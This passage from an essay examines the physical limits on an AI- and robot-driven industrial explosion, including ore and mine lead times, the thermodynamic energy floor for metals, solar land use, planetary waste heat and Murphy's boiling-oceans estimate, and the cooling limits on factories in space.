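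Binder finds that poorer ores barely slow growth, because mining is only about 1% of output. Doubling or tripling the equipment that mines need would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year. However, this estimate leaves out the time it takes to bring a mine into production, which is now 7 to 15 years. His calculation assumes that materials for buildings wait an average of six months before they are useful, which corresponds to about a year of construction. Robots and faster permits could shorten the wait for new mines, but an economy that doubles every year would need the ore almost at once.

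Davidson and Hadshar are less worried about resources. They argue that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes and better ways to mine. But those economies grew by only a few per cent a year, so they had decades to adapt.

Thermodynamics also sets a minimum on the energy needed to make metals from ore. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice this minimum, so even perfect engineering could cut their energy use by little more than half. The minimum still applies if electricity replaces coal.

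Solar farms also need land. Binder's panels would average 40 watts per square metre in a sunny place, so supplying 20 TW would take 500,000 square kilometres, about the area of Spain. Real solar farms need more land because they leave gaps between the rows of panels. Sunny deserts have enough space for several doublings, but each doubling would take as much new land as all the previous solar farms together.

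Today's economy would have to build the first machines, but as *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* points out, it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal to switch at once. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. For the first doubling, annual generation in the United States would have to rise by an average of more than 1,100 TWh each year, about eight times the increase in 2025. Gas turbines and grid connections already have waiting lists of five years or more.

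An energy shortage would do the most damage during this start-up period. Robots would still depend on diesel-powered mines, existing power stations and human-run supply chains. A deep recession could also stop companies from ordering robots. Once machines made nearly all their own parts and power, a high oil price or a fall in household savings would matter much less.

### When would waste heat become the limit?

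Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 TW of sunlight and radiates the same amount back to space as infrared. If nuclear or fusion plants added 1% to the absorbed heat, about 1,200 TW, the planet would warm until it radiated that much more. This extra heat would be 2.4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, comparable to the heating effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air since 1750.

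Because radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature, an extra 1% of heat raises the temperature by about 0.25%, or 0.6°C from the 255 kelvin at which the Earth radiates to space. Feedbacks, such as more water vapour in warmer air, would roughly triple this to about 2°C, on top of the warming from greenhouse gases.

Humanity's present energy use, rounded up to 20 TW, would reach 1,200 TW after about six doublings. In *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), Murphy considers growth of 2.3% a year, which he chose because it multiplies energy use by ten each century. Reaching 1,200 TW would take 180 years at that rate and nearly 300 at the recent rate of 1.4%. An industrial economy that started at 20 TW would get there in six years if its energy use doubled every year, or in about eight and a half if it doubled every 17 months.

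*Energy and Human Ambitions on a Finite Planet* (2022), an online discussion of Murphy's work, quotes his best-known result, that 2.3% annual growth in energy use would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in about 400 years. A simple calculation gives the same result. Heating the surface from its present average of 288 kelvin to 373 would require the planet to shed (373 ÷ 288)⁴, or 2.8, times as much heat as it does now. People would have to supply the extra heat, which is 1.8 times the absorbed sunlight, or about 220,000 TW. Starting from 20 TW, energy use growing at 2.3% a year would reach that level in a little over 400 years.

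Murphy argues that growth has to stop long before the oceans boil. Nobody expects it to continue until then, and he himself calls the assumptions behind his calculation deeply flawed. The calculation also shows that even fusion, often described as limitless, would have a limit on Earth.

### Does solar power add less heat?

Solar panels mostly use energy that would have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat only because they usually reflect less sunlight than the surface they cover. Suppose an average of 200 watts of sunlight falls on each square metre, and a panel reflects 10% of it and turns 20% into electricity. The panel absorbs 180 watts, including the 40 watts it turns into electricity, which later becomes heat somewhere else. Bright desert that reflects 35% would absorb 130 watts, so covering it with panels adds 50 watts of heat per square metre.

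| Source | Extra heat per unit of electricity |
|---|---|
| Fission or fusion plant, 33–40% efficient | 2.5–3 |
| Panels on desert that reflects 35% | 1.25 |
| Panels on grassland that reflects 20% | 0.5 |
| Panels on forest that reflects 12% | 0.1 |

Adding 1,200 TW of heat would therefore allow 400 to 480 TW of nuclear electricity, 960 TW from desert panels or 2,400 TW from panels on grassland. The grassland panels would cover 60 million square kilometres, 40% of the world's land, so land would probably run out before heat became the limit. (Clearing forest for panels would release carbon and destroy habitats, whatever its effect on reflected light.)

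Murphy calculates that panels with 20% efficiency covering all land would supply about 7,000 TW. Binder calculates 6,000 TW for his own design. Both figures are more than eight doublings above present use, but covering every field and city is not feasible. Covering a fifth of the land would supply about 1,200 TW by Binder's figure. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that limit less than two and a half years before it reached the limit for all land.

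Davidson and Hadshar assume a higher ceiling of 10,000 TW, supposing that robots could run on 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Panels with 20% efficiency could not supply that much even if they covered all land, so it would need better panels or a large part of the ocean. Producing 10,000 TW of heat from fusion instead would warm the Earth by about 5°C before feedbacks. They warn that the planet would become uninhabitable if people produced significantly more energy than it receives from the Sun, but serious warming would begin at about a hundredth of that level.

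### What would change if industry moved to space?

Factories in space could use far more sunlight and radiate their heat without warming the Earth. Humanity's present energy use could double six times before it increased the Earth's heat by 1%, and 44 times before it matched the Sun's output of about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ TW. An economy whose energy use somehow kept doubling every year would still reach that output in about 44 years.

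Cooling would limit what machines could build there. According to *Energy requirements of the singularity*, a solid sphere can cool itself by radiation only if its radius is at most 3*σT*⁴ ÷ (*ρΦ*), where *σ* is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, *T* the surface temperature, *ρ* the density and *Φ* the power used per kilogram. A sphere as dense as water that used 10 watts per kilogram and had a surface at 350 kelvin could be only about half a metre across. Larger factories would have to spread out into thin structures or pump their heat to big radiators.

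Sending the power back to Earth would bring back some of the heat problem, because each unit of electricity used on the ground would add a unit of heat. That is less than a nuclear plant adds for the same electricity, but more than solar panels on grassland add. Moving the factories off Earth as well would reduce the heat more than moving only the power plants.

Escaping the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules per kilogram, and rockets use several times that. Binder's thin panels take about 41 megajoules per kilogram to make, so launching one would take more energy than making it. In constant sunlight, a panel that survived conditions in space could still generate as much energy within weeks as was used to make and launch it. The harder problem is making heavy machinery in space from materials mined there. Until robots can do that, an industry in space would depend on mines, factories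 and launch sites on Earth.
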